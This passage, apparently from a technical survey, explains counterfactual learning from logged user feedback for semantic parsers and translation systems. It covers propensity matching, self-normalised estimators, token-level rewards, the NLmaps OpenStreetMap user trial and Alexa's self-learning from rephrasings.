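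Results going back to 2008 show that learning from a log without exploration is impossible in general. Lawrence and colleagues argue that it can still work for language because the inputs vary. The same phrase appears in many sentences, and the system translates it differently depending on the words around it, so the log as a whole contains some of the exploration that each entry lacks. In a parser, feedback on "papers at ICRA 2015" provides some evidence about how to handle a year, and the network can apply it to "papers at ACL 2016" because it uses the same weights for both.

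They tested the idea by adapting a German-to-English system to transcripts of TED talks. A program computed the reward by comparing each translation with a human one. On BLEU, which measures overlap with the human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the starting system scored 22.76, and one tuned on the human translations themselves scored 25.58.

| Training method | Gain from a log of best guesses | Gain from a log of random samples |
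|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised objective | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus a model that predicts rewards | 1.41 | 2.04 |
| The same, with the model's influence tuned | 2.02 | 2.09 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant, and Lawrence and colleagues concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable in practice. This may not hold for approval flags on queries. Lawrence's team used graded rewards, so even a mediocre translation produced a usable signal, and a program computed the rewards, so they contained no careless mistakes.

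Estimating a new system's quality was harder than improving it. Estimates from 10,000 randomly sampled translations missed another system's true score by 1 to 8 BLEU points, while the best training method gained about 2. An operator therefore could not tell from the log alone whether the new version was better than the old one.

### Any positive reward raises the probability

Deterministic propensity matching has a second fault, which appears during training. Its gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

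$$\nabla \hat V_{\mathrm{DPM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)$$

Every factor in front of the last term is zero or positive, so an output with a reward of 0.1 gains probability, only more slowly than one with a reward of 0.9. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that the objective reaches its maximum when the new system gives probability 1 to every logged output with a positive reward. A system trained that far would copy the old one, except for outputs with a reward of exactly 0.

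Dividing by real propensities does not prevent this. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call the problem propensity overfitting and illustrate it with a system that picks one of many outputs at random. If we rescale the rewards in their example to between 0 and 1, the reward is 1 for the right output and 0.5 for any other. With 100 outputs, each has a propensity of 0.01. If no input occurs twice in the log, a new system can copy every logged choice, and its estimated reward is then at least $0.5 / 0.01 = 50$. The best possible system has a true expected reward of 1 and an estimate near 1, so training selects the system that copies the log.

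Approval flags give rewards of only 0 or 1, so deterministic propensity matching reaches its maximum when the parser gives probability 1 to every approved query. Bandit-to-supervised conversion has the same goal, but deterministic propensity matching also multiplies each update by $\pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)$. An approved query to which the parser gives a probability of 0.01 therefore moves the weights a hundred times less than it would in ordinary supervised training. Rejected queries have no effect in either method.

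The outcome also depends on how one codes the flags. Coding a yes as 0 and a no as −1, instead of 1 and 0, lowers all rewards by the same amount, but training can then reach the maximum simply by avoiding rejected outputs, and a yes has no effect. Swaminathan and Joachims measured the effect of such a shift on a log with known propensities. On a dataset with 22 possible labels per item, a method based on the plain estimate got about 2.2 labels wrong per item when the rewards were zero or positive. After the shift it got 17.3 wrong, worse than guessing.

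### Dividing by the total weight

Swaminathan and Joachims detect the problem by adding up the weights. If the old system had full support, the average weight should be close to 1 for any new system, because the expected value of $\pi_w / \mu$ is 1. On the same dataset, the average was 2.8 with the original rewards, a sign that the new system was overfitting to the logged outputs, and practically 0 after the shift, when it was avoiding them. Their remedy is to divide by this average:

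$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t) / \mu(z_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t) / \mu(z_t \mid x_t)}$$

This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the rewards in the log, so it always stays within their range, and adding a constant to all the rewards adds the same constant to the estimate. It has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. On the dataset with 22 labels, the self-normalised method got about 2.1 labels wrong under either coding.

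For a parser that shows only its best guess, the propensities are all 1 and drop out of the formula. Lawrence and colleagues used this version in their translation experiments. Suppose a log has two entries, for different questions, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Since the questions differ, the new parser can give the first output any probability $p_1$ and the second any probability $p_2$.

| $p_1$ (reward 0.9) | $p_2$ (reward 0.1) | Plain average, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9p_1 + 0.1p_2)$ | Ratio, $(0.9p_1 + 0.1p_2)/(p_1 + p_2)$ |
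|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.9 |

The plain average is largest when both outputs have probability 1, and the ratio is largest when the second output has probability 0. The gradient of the ratio explains the difference:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_t \big(r_t - \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}\big)\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)}$$

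Training now compares each reward with the current weighted average. Outputs with above-average rewards gain probability, and those with below-average rewards lose it. With approval flags, a rejected query has a reward of 0, which is below the average as soon as the new parser gives any probability to an approved query. Rejections therefore affect training, which they don't do under the plain objective or bandit-to-supervised conversion.

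The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the ratio. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so a parser that gives the good output a probability of 0.01 scores as well as one that gives it 1. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove that the ratio is at its maximum whenever at least one output with the highest reward has a nonzero probability and every output with a lower reward has zero probability. If the log had a third entry with a reward of 0.85, training to the maximum would push that output's probability to zero too. With flags, raising the probability of approved queries doesn't increase the ratio once the rejected ones have zero probability. Stopping the training early, when accuracy on separate test questions peaks, keeps the parser from reaching the maximum.

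The ratio also doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. If users reject the query without the year, training takes probability away from it, which may go to the right query or to the one that returns authors. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler recommend adding a model that predicts the reward of outputs nobody has judged, so that probability moves towards those with a high predicted reward. This gave the largest gains in the translation experiments, although the model's predictions were off by 15 BLEU points for a typical sentence. With a parser, such a model would learn from the users' flags and reproduce any mistakes that users make consistently.

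The ratio also loses its original justification under deterministic logging. The average weight is then the average probability that the new parser gives to the old parser's outputs, which equals 1 only if the new parser copies the old one. The ratio measures how much users liked the old parser's queries, with more weight on those to which the new parser gives higher probability. That may be a useful training signal, but a new parser could score 0.9 on it even if no user has seen most of its own queries.

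### A normaliser for small batches

Neural networks train on small random batches, but the ratio for the whole log is not the average of the ratios for its batches. If each batch held one entry from the two-entry log, the ratio would be $0.9p_1 / p_1 = 0.9$ or $0.1p_2 / p_2 = 0.1$ whatever the probabilities were, and the network would learn nothing. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler were able to use batches of 10,000 or more sentences because their translation model was linear and small. For their neural parser, Lawrence and Riezler used batches of 80.

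Their solution is to compute the denominator separately, over the whole log of $n$ entries, with weights $w'$ from an earlier point in training. The numerator uses the current weights and the current batch of $m$ entries:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OSL}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)}{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{w'}(z_t \mid x_t)}$$

They call this the one-step-late normaliser, after a similar trick in an older statistical algorithm, and refresh the denominator from time to time. They write that this keeps the desirable properties of the ratio, but concede that it loses "the formal justification from the perspective of control variates", the statistical theory behind dividing by a quantity whose expected value is known.

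The gradient shows how much goes missing. Between refreshes the denominator is a fixed number $C$, so

$$\nabla \hat V_{\mathrm{OSL}} = \frac{1}{C} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\, \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)$$

This is the gradient of the plain objective multiplied by $1/C$. It no longer subtracts the current average, so it no longer pushes down the probability of poor outputs. In the two-entry example, $C = 0.5$ when both probabilities are 0.5. As $p_2$ increases from there, the true ratio initially falls at a rate of 0.4, while the one-step-late objective rises at a rate of 0.1. Refreshing the denominator changes the size of this slope but never its sign, so training moves both outputs towards probability 1, as it does without a normaliser. Directly after giving the one-step-late formula, Kreutzer and colleagues write that self-normalisation discourages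 raising the probability of poor outputs. That is true of the ratio but not of the version with a fixed denominator.

With approval flags, a rejected query affects only the size of the updates. If the parser still gives it a high probability, $C$ is larger and the steps towards approved queries are smaller.

An experiment with simulated feedback fits this analysis. Lawrence and Riezler's parser reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.85 without a normaliser and 63.82 with a denominator computed once at the start. Refreshing the denominator four times in each pass through the data gave 64.41, which is significantly better than computing it once but not significantly better than using no normaliser. A refreshed denominator also helped when the reward was a single mark per query. The direction of each update is the same for a given batch, so any gain must come from how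 the size of the updates changes during training.

Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, found a way to train on small batches that keeps the downward push. They subtract a constant $\lambda$ from every reward:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} (r_t - \lambda)\, \frac{\pi_w(z_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(z_t \mid x_t)}$$

This is an ordinary sum, so it can be split into batches of any size. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two entries of the example get factors of 0.4 and −0.4, and the maximum is at $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0$. They train one network for each of several values of $\lambda$, then compute the full ratio for each network and keep the network with the highest ratio. One of these values leads to the same network as maximising the ratio directly. In a test on image recognition, their network matched one trained on complete labels once it had enough feedback.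 The old system in that test had an error rate of 49%, but it chose its outputs at random with known propensities, unlike a parser that shows only its best guess.

The usual choice of $\lambda$ in reinforcement learning, the expected reward of the system in training, was far from the best in their experiments. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest the running average of the rewards, which is easy to compute and gives rejected outputs a negative factor. For evaluating a system rather than training one, Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that subtracting the best constant and adding it back afterwards gives an estimate at least as accurate as the ratio when the log is large. The ratio behaves like the same method with the constant fixed at the system's true expected reward, which is generally not the best choice. The proof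 assumes that the weights average 1, and a log of best guesses breaks that assumption.

### Rewards on parts of a query

All these objectives give one reward to a whole query. Suppose the parser answers "papers at ACL 2016" with a query that is right except for its last condition, `year = 2015`. The user rejects it, the reward is 0, and the parser learns nothing from it under either the plain objective or the one-step-late version. Subtracting a constant from the reward would lower the probability of the whole query, including the parts that are right.

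Lawrence and Riezler therefore give a reward $r_{t,j}$ to each token $j$ of a query and maximise

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{T}}(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{j} r_{t,j}\, \log \pi_w(z_{t,j} \mid z_{t,1}, \ldots, z_{t,j-1}, x_t)$$

The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so each token can have its own reward. In the example, the token "2015" gets 0 and every other token gets 1. Training then makes the parser more likely to join papers to venues, to look for "acl" among the venue names and to include a condition on the year. In the trial where users checked map queries statement by statement, they marked at least one part wrong in nearly half of the queries, so a method that uses only fully approved queries discards a lot of correct material.

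Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, say that training with this objective ignores wrong tokens. The parser does not learn to avoid "2015", and it cannot learn from this entry that "2016" belongs there. It has to learn that from other questions in which it copied the year correctly and the user approved.

Using logarithms also has a drawback, since a sum of log probabilities does not estimate expected reward. If every token of a query gets the same flag, the objective becomes exactly bandit-to-supervised conversion, which trains on approved queries and leaves out rejected ones. The objective is best understood as that conversion applied to parts of queries, so any advantage over the original has to come from the correct parts of queries that are wrong as a whole. Lawrence and Riezler also combine the objective with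 the one-step-late normaliser, dividing a sum of log probabilities by an average probability. The result is no longer a weighted average of rewards, but with the denominator fixed the division again only rescales the updates.

Each term also depends on the tokens before it, including wrong ones. If the parser begins by returning authors instead of papers, the user has to decide whether a later join that makes sense only for authors is right or wrong. An early mistake that changes the rest of the query makes later tokens harder to mark and their marks less useful for training.

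Token-level rewards cannot show that something is missing from a query. In the query that leaves out the year, every token is correct. A user who checks each part against the question and finds nothing wrong gives every token a reward of 1, so training makes the parser more likely to leave out the year again.

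## Map queries that non-experts checked statement by statement

Lawrence and Riezler devised their token rewards for a parser that answers questions about OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers build. The volunteers describe each place with tags, which pair a key with a value, such as `tourism: hotel`. The parser translates English questions into a language built on Overpass, OpenStreetMap's own query language. Few people know the parser's language, so a team could not easily hire a freelancer to correct rejected queries the way Iyer and colleagues did.

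Users cannot judge the answers either. If a parser counted restaurants when asked for the number of hotels in Paris, the user would see a plausible number instead of the correct 951 and, as Lawrence and Riezler point out, never learn that the parser had misinterpreted the question. Words such as "near" cause a different problem, because there is no single correct list of places near a station. Lawrence and Riezler therefore had users check statements about the query.

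### From a query to a form

The software looks for certain tokens in the query, and each produces one kind of statement. There are eight kinds:

| Statement | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Town | `area` | Bordeaux |
| Reference Point | `center` | name : Nantes |
| POI(s), the places to find | The tags under `search`, or under `nwr` if there is no reference point | amenity : charging station |
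| Question Type | `qtype` | How many |
| Proximity | `around` | Around/Near |
| Restriction | `around` together with `topx` | Closest POI only |
| Distance | `maxdist` | Around town distance |
| Cardinal Direction | `north`, `east`, `south` or `west` | South |

The statements appear below the question, under the heading "Information found in Question?", with a Yes and a No button beside each. Users must choose one for every statement before they can submit the form.

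Some mistakes are obvious in this format. For "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the parser produced a query with the direction South. Others depend on what a tag means. For "Is there Wayside Shrines near Nantes", it chose the tag `historic : wayside cross`, and a user may not know whether a shrine counts as a cross. The form therefore includes tooltips that show a tag's description from the OpenStreetMap wiki, such as "A place for parking cars" for `amenity : parking`.

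The form lists what the query contains, so users can see an omission only if it changes one of the statements. For "capacity Charging stations in Bordeaux", the parser's query returned locations instead of capacities, and the form showed the question type as "Where", which a user could mark as wrong. If the parser dropped "closest", the form would only be one line shorter, with no wrong statement to mark.

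### One question, from marks to rewards

Staniek and Riezler (2021), in *Error-Aware Interactive Semantic Parsing of OpenStreetMap*, reused the form and reproduced one that a user had filled out. The question was "closest Off License from Lyon", an off-licence being a British shop that sells alcohol to take away. The parser's query, with its brackets restored, was:

```
query(around(center(nwr(keyval('name','Lyon'))),
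             search(nwr(keyval('shop','wine'))),
             maxdist(DIST_INTOWN), topx(1)),
      qtype(latlong))
```

The query looks for wine shops within a preset distance of Lyon, keeps the closest and returns its coordinates. Without the brackets, it has 18 tokens. The user marked one statement as wrong, and when the system asked "Did you mean wine or alcohol?", chose alcohol. Under the rule that Lawrence and Riezler used, a token gets a reward of 0 if the user marked its statement wrong and 1 otherwise:

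| Tokens | Statement | Mark | Reward for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name`, `Lyon` | Reference Point: name : Lyon | Yes | 1 |
| `shop`, `wine` | POI(s): shop : wine | No | 0 |
| `qtype`, `latlong` | Question Type: Where | Yes | 1 |
| `around` | Proximity: Around/Near | Yes | 1 |
| `topx`, `1` | Restriction: Closest POI only | Yes | 1 |
| `maxdist`, `DIST_INTOWN` | None on this form | None | 1 |

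The remaining tokens only give the query its structure, and they also get 1. Training then makes 16 of the 18 tokens more likely and leaves out the other two.

The rewards are more fine-grained than the user's marks. The user rejected the whole tag, so `shop` and `wine` both get 0, although `shop` is also part of the correct tag for a shop that sells all kinds of alcohol, `shop : alcohol`. The distance gets 1 although nobody checked it.

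### Nine users and 995 queries

Lawrence and Riezler used NLmaps v2, a corpus of 28,609 questions with gold queries. They trained a first parser on 2,000 random pairs and set aside 2,000 for testing and 1,843 for deciding when to stop training. The parser never trained on the gold queries for the remaining 22,765 questions.

The first parser had an F1 score of 57.45 on the test questions. This is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of all test questions that the parser answered fully correctly, and precision, the same share among only the questions for which its query returned something. The score therefore measures whether answers are correct, while the users judged queries.

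The parser produced its most probable query for each of 1,000 of the remaining questions. Five of these queries were invalid. Nine recruited users judged the other 995, with one user per query, because a real service would not collect several opinions on the same output. Lawrence and Riezler therefore could not measure how often two users would agree.

Users took 16.4 seconds per form on average, but the times varied widely. They finished 728 forms in under ten seconds, so the other 267 must have taken at least 34 seconds on average. Filling out the whole log took about four and a half hours. By comparison, the expert whom Yih and colleagues timed needed 21 seconds to build a complete gold query for a different database. The form saves little time per query, and its main advantage is that people who can't write queries can fill it out.

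For 531 of the 995 queries, users marked every statement as correct. Bandit-to-supervised conversion trained on these alone.

### What training on the marks achieved

Lawrence and Riezler also built a much larger log without users. The first parser answered all 22,765 questions, and a program compared its queries with the gold queries. A whole query got a reward of 1 only if it was identical to the gold query, and a token got 1 if the same token stood at the same position there. The table shows the gain in F1 over the first parser, averaged over three training runs:

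| Training method | 995 queries judged by users | 22,765 queries judged by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit-to-supervised conversion | +0.34 | +5.77 |
| Deterministic propensity matching | +0.59 | +4.35 |
| The same, with the one-step-late normaliser | +0.56 | +5.46 |
| Token rewards | +0.66 | +6.40 |
| Token rewards with the normaliser | +0.99 | +6.96 |

The paper's text gives 7.45 and 6.24 where its table has 6.96 and 5.77. The table's figures are the ones to use, because they match the scores listed beside them and Lawrence and Riezler repeated them in their conference slides. The figures in the text would both fit a first parser that scored about 57.0, so they may come from an earlier run.

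With the users' marks, the gain from bandit-to-supervised conversion was too small to be statistically significant. Only token rewards with the normaliser did significantly better than both the first parser and the conversion, and the gain was only about one point, or roughly 20 of the 2,000 test questions.

In the simulated log, conversion alone achieved more than four fifths of the best gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which whole queries were right, and the partial credit added about 1.2 points. The statements may still matter a lot, because users had to check them to produce the mark on the whole query. No condition had users judge answers instead, so the trial cannot show how much better such marks are than a yes or no to an answer such as "951 hotels".

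The larger log was 23 times the size of the users' log and gave seven times the gain. Lawrence and Riezler did not train on only 995 simulated judgements, so their results don't separate the effect of users' mistakes from the effect of log size. The program also marked queries differently from the form. It would reward `shop` and `wine` separately, but if the parser inserted one extra token early in a query, every later token would be out of position and could get 0.

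Lawrence's doctoral thesis, *Response-Based and Counterfactual Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks in NLP* (2018), compared learning from the simulated log with training on gold answers for the same questions. Training on gold answers gave a gain of 12.00 points, because the learner could try up to ten queries per question and check every result. But it was about ten times slower, and for many map questions nobody could supply gold answers.

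### Nearly all the repairs were to tags

Lawrence and Riezler examined the test questions that the first parser got wrong and the best new one got right. When training used the users' marks, 90% of these repairs corrected a tag, 6% the type of question and 4% the structure of the query. For "closest Florist from Manchester in walking distance", the first parser used the tag `landuse: retail`, and the new one used `shop: florist`.

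Most of the repairs were to tags, largely because most of the errors were wrong tags. Lawrence counted 1,463 errors by the first parser on the test set, of which 1,248 were wrong tags. Training on the users' marks reduced the total to 1,415. Errors in query structure stayed at 70, whereas training on the larger simulated log cut them to 38.

Tags are also easiest for a parser to learn with this method. If it picks the right tag for a florist in one city and the wrong one in another, it can learn from its own correct choices. It has fewer chances to do this with structural errors.

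The new parser probably also broke some queries that had worked. Shares of exactly 90%, 6% and 4% require at least 50 repaired questions. If the net gain was about 20, at least about 30 questions must have gone from right to wrong.

### Did the users approve too much?

Users judged 53% of the 995 queries entirely correct. In the simulated log, only 46.27% of the same parser's queries were identical to the gold query. If that share also held for the judged queries, about 460 of them matched the gold query, so users approved at least 71 that did not.

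The difference is more than four standard errors, so chance does not explain it if the 1,000 questions were a random sample. The thesis calls them a random subset, but the paper says they were the first 1,000 of the 22,765. If the corpus was still in its original order, the early questions could have been easier. This is unlikely, because the forms in the supplement come from different parts of the sample and mix questions from templates with others that the templates could not have produced.

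Some approved queries may have been right without matching the gold query. The first parser's F1 score implies that it answered at most 57.45% of the test questions correctly, so up to 11% of its queries could have differed from the gold query but returned the right answer. The 71 approved queries are about 7%, so they could all be of this kind. Staniek and Riezler found many such queries in a later study, where their parser had an F1 score of 43.07 on a set of questions for which none of its queries matched the gold query.

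But a right answer does not prove that the query was right. "Is there Wayside Shrines near Nantes" allows only yes or no, so a query for wayside crosses can easily return the correct answer. The gold queries are also unreliable. Staniek and Riezler found "Off License" paired with `shop : wine` in one question and `shop : alcohol` in another, and a question about bars paired with the tag for pubs. A careful user who rejects "pub" for "bars" disagrees with the gold query, and each such rejection means users approved one more non-matching query than the estimated 71.

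Leniency could also account for the gap. Most users took less than ten seconds, which leaves little time to read descriptions of tags, and it is easy to mark Yes on every line when the statements all look plausible. Lawrence and Riezler had a gold query for each of the 995 questions and could have checked each mark against it. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports this comparison, so it is unknown how often users accepted wrong statements.

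### Questions that software wrote for a test that software wrote

Of the 28,609 pairs in the corpus, 2,380 came from an earlier, hand-annotated corpus. Software generated most of the rest from templates. It took phrases from a list that links them to tags, such as "cash machine" to `amenity: atm`, and combined each with one of 30 cities, a type of question and sometimes a distance. This raised the number of distinct tags from 477 to 6,582, but the questions became shorter and simpler.

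In an experiment reported in the supplement, Lawrence and Riezler trained one parser on the hand-annotated corpus and another on the same data plus 15,000 generated pairs. The extra pairs raised the F1 score from 28.31 to 79.17 on test questions from the new corpus, but only from 73.56 to 75.65 on those from the old corpus.

Staniek and Riezler also found that the test questions were often near copies of the training questions, because templates had generated the questions before the data was split. "Cinema in Nantes" was in one set and "cinemas in Paris" in the other. A user who approves a tag for one city therefore helps the parser with a test question about another. This makes the gains from feedback look larger than they would be for users who word their questions freely.

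The recruited users were not the people who had asked the questions, either. Someone looking for a shop in Lyon knows whether they want wine or whisky, but a recruited user has to guess. *NLmaps* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2016) had already presented a public version of the system, with a web interface that offered several ways to give feedback. Lawrence and Riezler left adding the new form to that interface for future work.

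### What later work on the corpus changed

*NLMaps Web* (Will, 2021), also from Heidelberg University, measured how far the template questions were from real ones. Will had noticed that parsers trained on NLmaps v2 did poorly on new questions, so he corrected some of its wrong tags and generated more questions with more varied wording and place names. He then put a parser trained on this improved corpus into a new web interface and hired 12 people, mainly through OpenStreetMap forums, to type their own questions and correct the parser's queries, which produced 3,773 question-query pairs. On the test portion of these pairs, a parser trained on v2 exactly matched the gold query, a strict measure, for only 5.2% of questions, compared with 28.9% for one trained on the improved corpus. Further training on the annotators' pairs raised the figure to 58.8%.

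Will's interface lets users mark a query as right or wrong or correct it in a web form, and he trained the parser on the corrections. His annotators had completed a tutorial and could use tools for finding tags, so they were better prepared than Lawrence and Riezler's users. In simulations, he also updated the parser after each new pair instead of training on all pairs at once. Training was unstable when each update used only the latest pair. With older examples and earlier corrections mixed in, the parser reached 53.0%, still below the result of training on everything in one batch.

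Staniek and Riezler removed the near copies from the test set and changed how the system generates questions. The system finds the token with the most uncertain prediction and offers the parser's second-ranked choice as an alternative. The question about wine and alcohol was generated this way. When a program answered these questions from the gold queries, the F1 score rose from 90.26 to 91.47.

They also collected marks from people on 930 queries that contained a mistake or an ambiguity. Rejected tokens now got a reward of −0.5 instead of 0, so training made them less likely. This raised the share of exact matches from 84.84% to 85.01%, about seven more of the 4,156 test queries. The increase was statistically significant, but the parser was already strong and the log was small, so the experiment gives little evidence of how marks would affect a weaker parser.

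More recent work uses Overpass itself. *Text-to-OverpassQL* (2023) introduced 8,352 Overpass queries with matching English requests and tested both purpose-trained parsers and large language models on them. *OsmT* (2025) also trains models to describe a query in English. Such descriptions could replace the fixed statements on the form, but they can omit important details. In one example, most of the models compared named the right kind of place but didn't mention that the query returns a count. A user relying on such a description could not tell whether the query would return a map of hotels or a count (951).

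## Voice assistants that learn when users rephrase or interrupt

The people who checked map queries for Lawrence and Riezler filled in a form for each one. Someone who asks a kitchen speaker for a song will not do that, so companies that run voice assistants look for feedback in what their customers do next. Amazon's researchers have published several ways of learning from this behaviour and tested most of them on millions of Alexa users.

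A voice assistant's speech recognition turns sound into text. Its semantic parser, which developers usually call natural language understanding, then chooses a domain (a broad subject area), an intent (the action the customer wants) and slots (the details). Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, give the example "Play a song by Taylor Swift", where the domain is Music, the intent is Play Song and "Taylor Swift" fills the slot for the artist. Alexa passes this interpretation to an application, which Amazon calls a skill, and the skill carries it out much as a database runs an SQL query.

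Park and colleagues list behaviour that suggests a customer is unhappy. Customers cancel the request, talk over the answer, abandon a dialogue partway through, start the next sentence with "no" or "I said", or rephrase the request. Some of the assistant's replies also count, such as "I don't know that one."

Learning from rephrasings and interruptions does not require anyone to judge a query. The customer also asked the question and knows what they wanted, unlike the recruited users in the map trial. A customer recognises a wrong song within seconds, but someone who asks for the UV index cannot tell from the number whether it is right.

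### Replacing a failed request with one that worked

Customers often correct a failed request themselves. If Alexa mishears someone as saying "play maj and dragons" and finds no such artist, some people give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some say "play imagine dragons" more clearly. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes software that collects these corrections. When the same failed text comes up again from a later customer, the software replaces it with the successful version before it reaches the parser, which does not change.

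The software works through three months of anonymised logs in these steps:

1. It cuts the log into sessions. Two requests from the same customer and device belong to one session if no more than 45 seconds separate them.
2. It replaces each request with the parser's interpretation, so that different wordings of the same request count together.
3. It ends each session with a mark for success or failure. A session fails if the customer stops the assistant, or leaves after a reply such as "Sorry, I can't find the artist." Every other session counts as a success.
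4. It counts how often each interpretation follows each other one, and turns the counts into probabilities.

The result is an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities until it enters a state that it cannot leave. Here the two final states are success and failure. For a request $s$, the software gives every possible replacement $t$ the score

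$$\Phi(t) = P(\text{success} \mid t) \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$$

where $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a session which starts at $s$ is at $t$ after $n$ steps. The sum is the expected number of visits to $t$, so the score is the probability that the session ends in success directly after $t$. The software picks the highest score. If that belongs to $s$ itself, it leaves the request alone.

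Suppose 100 customers say "play shadow by lady gaga" and Alexa finds no such song. Fifty give up and the other fifty say "play shallow by lady gaga", of whom 45 let the song play and five stop it. The original request scores 0 and the replacement scores $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so the software replaces the original. If Alexa instead plays some other song, 60 customers might let it play while the other 40 ask for "Shallow" and get it. The original then scores 0.6 and the replacement 0.4, so the software keeps the original, even if all 100 customers wanted "Shallow".

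The full calculation would require inverting a matrix with about a million rows. Ponnusamy and colleagues avoid this by following each chain for at most five steps, because about 97.3% of the interpretations reach an end state within a short path, typically five steps.

Several checks limit the harm from bad rewrites. The software ignores patterns that too few customers share. A separate model estimates from the request and Alexa's reply whether the customer had trouble. The software drops any rewrite that does significantly worse on this measure than the unchanged request, at the 1% level. A rewrite that few people trigger may never be used enough to fail this test. The software mines the logs again every day, and annotators check a sample of rewrites every week.

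Before the release, annotators judged 5,679 distinct rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained to turn failed requests into successful rephrasings reached only 55.2% on the same requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues then ran an A/B test, in which some customers got the rewriting system and the rest did not. Over more than two weeks, rewriting cut the rate of failed requests by over 30%. That figure apparently covers only the requests that the software rewrote, and the researchers do not report what share of all requests these were. Three months after the release, rewrites that had significantly helped outnumbered those that had significantly harmed by 11.8 to 1. This ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however many customers it affected.

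The software learned bad rewrites when users settled for something other than what they wanted. It rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as "play carter four by lil wayne", which Ponnusamy and colleagues trace to a period when the original request often failed and people asked for something similar instead. It also rewrote "play swaggy playlist" as "shuffle my songs", because customers whose request failed tried many different things, and the generic request was the one their attempts had in common.

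### Rewrites that distort later feedback

Once the rewrites are in service, the log no longer shows how customers would have reacted without them. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, illustrate this with the request "play theme", a common mishearing of "play team". The software learns to replace it with "play team by lorde", and customers stop complaining. In the next log, "play theme" looks like a successful request, so the software drops the rewrite, the complaints return, and the cycle repeats.

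Treating the rewrite as if the customer had spoken it causes the opposite error. If "play la da dee" works well until some component rewrites it as "play lady", the resulting complaints count against "play la da dee", even though that request wasn't at fault.

Ponnusamy and colleagues solve this by comparing requests that the system rewrote with identical requests that it left alone. They estimate the success rate of each group and calculate the probability that the rewritten group's rate is higher. If it probably is, the chain runs through the rewrite; otherwise, the chain mostly skips it. The comparison needs some customers whose request went through unchanged, which is a version of the support condition in off-policy learning.

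In a test of nearly six weeks, the new version reduced failures compared with the old one in all six languages tried, by between 22.73% for German and 31.22% for French. A popular rewrite can still persist after it suddenly starts failing, for example when a song disappears from the catalogue, because its many past successes outweigh the first complaints. Ponnusamy and colleagues estimate that reversing the decision could take about as many failures as there were earlier successes, and they rely on separate, faster checks in the meantime.

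### Training labels from live traffic

Park and colleagues use the same behaviour to correct the parser's choice of interpretation. They start with two existing detectors. One finds requests that left the customer dissatisfied, which they call defects, and the other finds rephrasings. Each has an F1 score above 0.70. A detector with precision and recall of 0.7 would be wrong about three in ten of the requests it flagged and would miss three in ten of the real cases.

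A customer's dissatisfaction does not show which component failed. Speech recognition may have transcribed the request wrongly, the parser may have misinterpreted it, or the skill may have given a bad answer to a correctly understood request. Park and colleagues train a defect identification model, which receives the same inputs as the parser and predicts whether the request will end in a defect. They reason that if those inputs are enough to predict the failure, they are also enough for the parser to learn a different choice. The method keeps only confident predictions, which favours recurring failures.

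Annotators traced the causes of 1,000 defects before this filter and 1,000 after it. Parser errors rose from 14.3% to 39.0% of defects, while bad answers from skills fell from 24.8% to 11.3%. Speech recognition errors stayed almost level, at 29.8% and 29.1%. Phrases that the speech recognizer regularly gets wrong fail as predictably as phrases that the parser regularly gets wrong, so predictability alone cannot separate the two kinds of error.

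The next step is to find a better interpretation for each remaining defect. Park and colleagues extract over 8 million pairs from the logs, each made up of a failed request and a successful rephrasing from the same session. They assume that the interpretation of the rephrasing is also right for the original. In one of their examples, a customer asks "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?" and hears that there aren't any missions near Long Beach. The customer then asks for the weather in San Diego and gets it, so the failed question would be labeled as a weather request instead of a general-knowledge question.

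Some failures have no such rephrasing, so a defect correction model learns from the pairs to judge which interpretation suits a failed request. It chooses only among the parser's top few candidates, so it cannot repair a request whose correct interpretation is not among them. Annotators compared 1,000 of the new labels with the parser's original choices and found 399 better and 77 worse.

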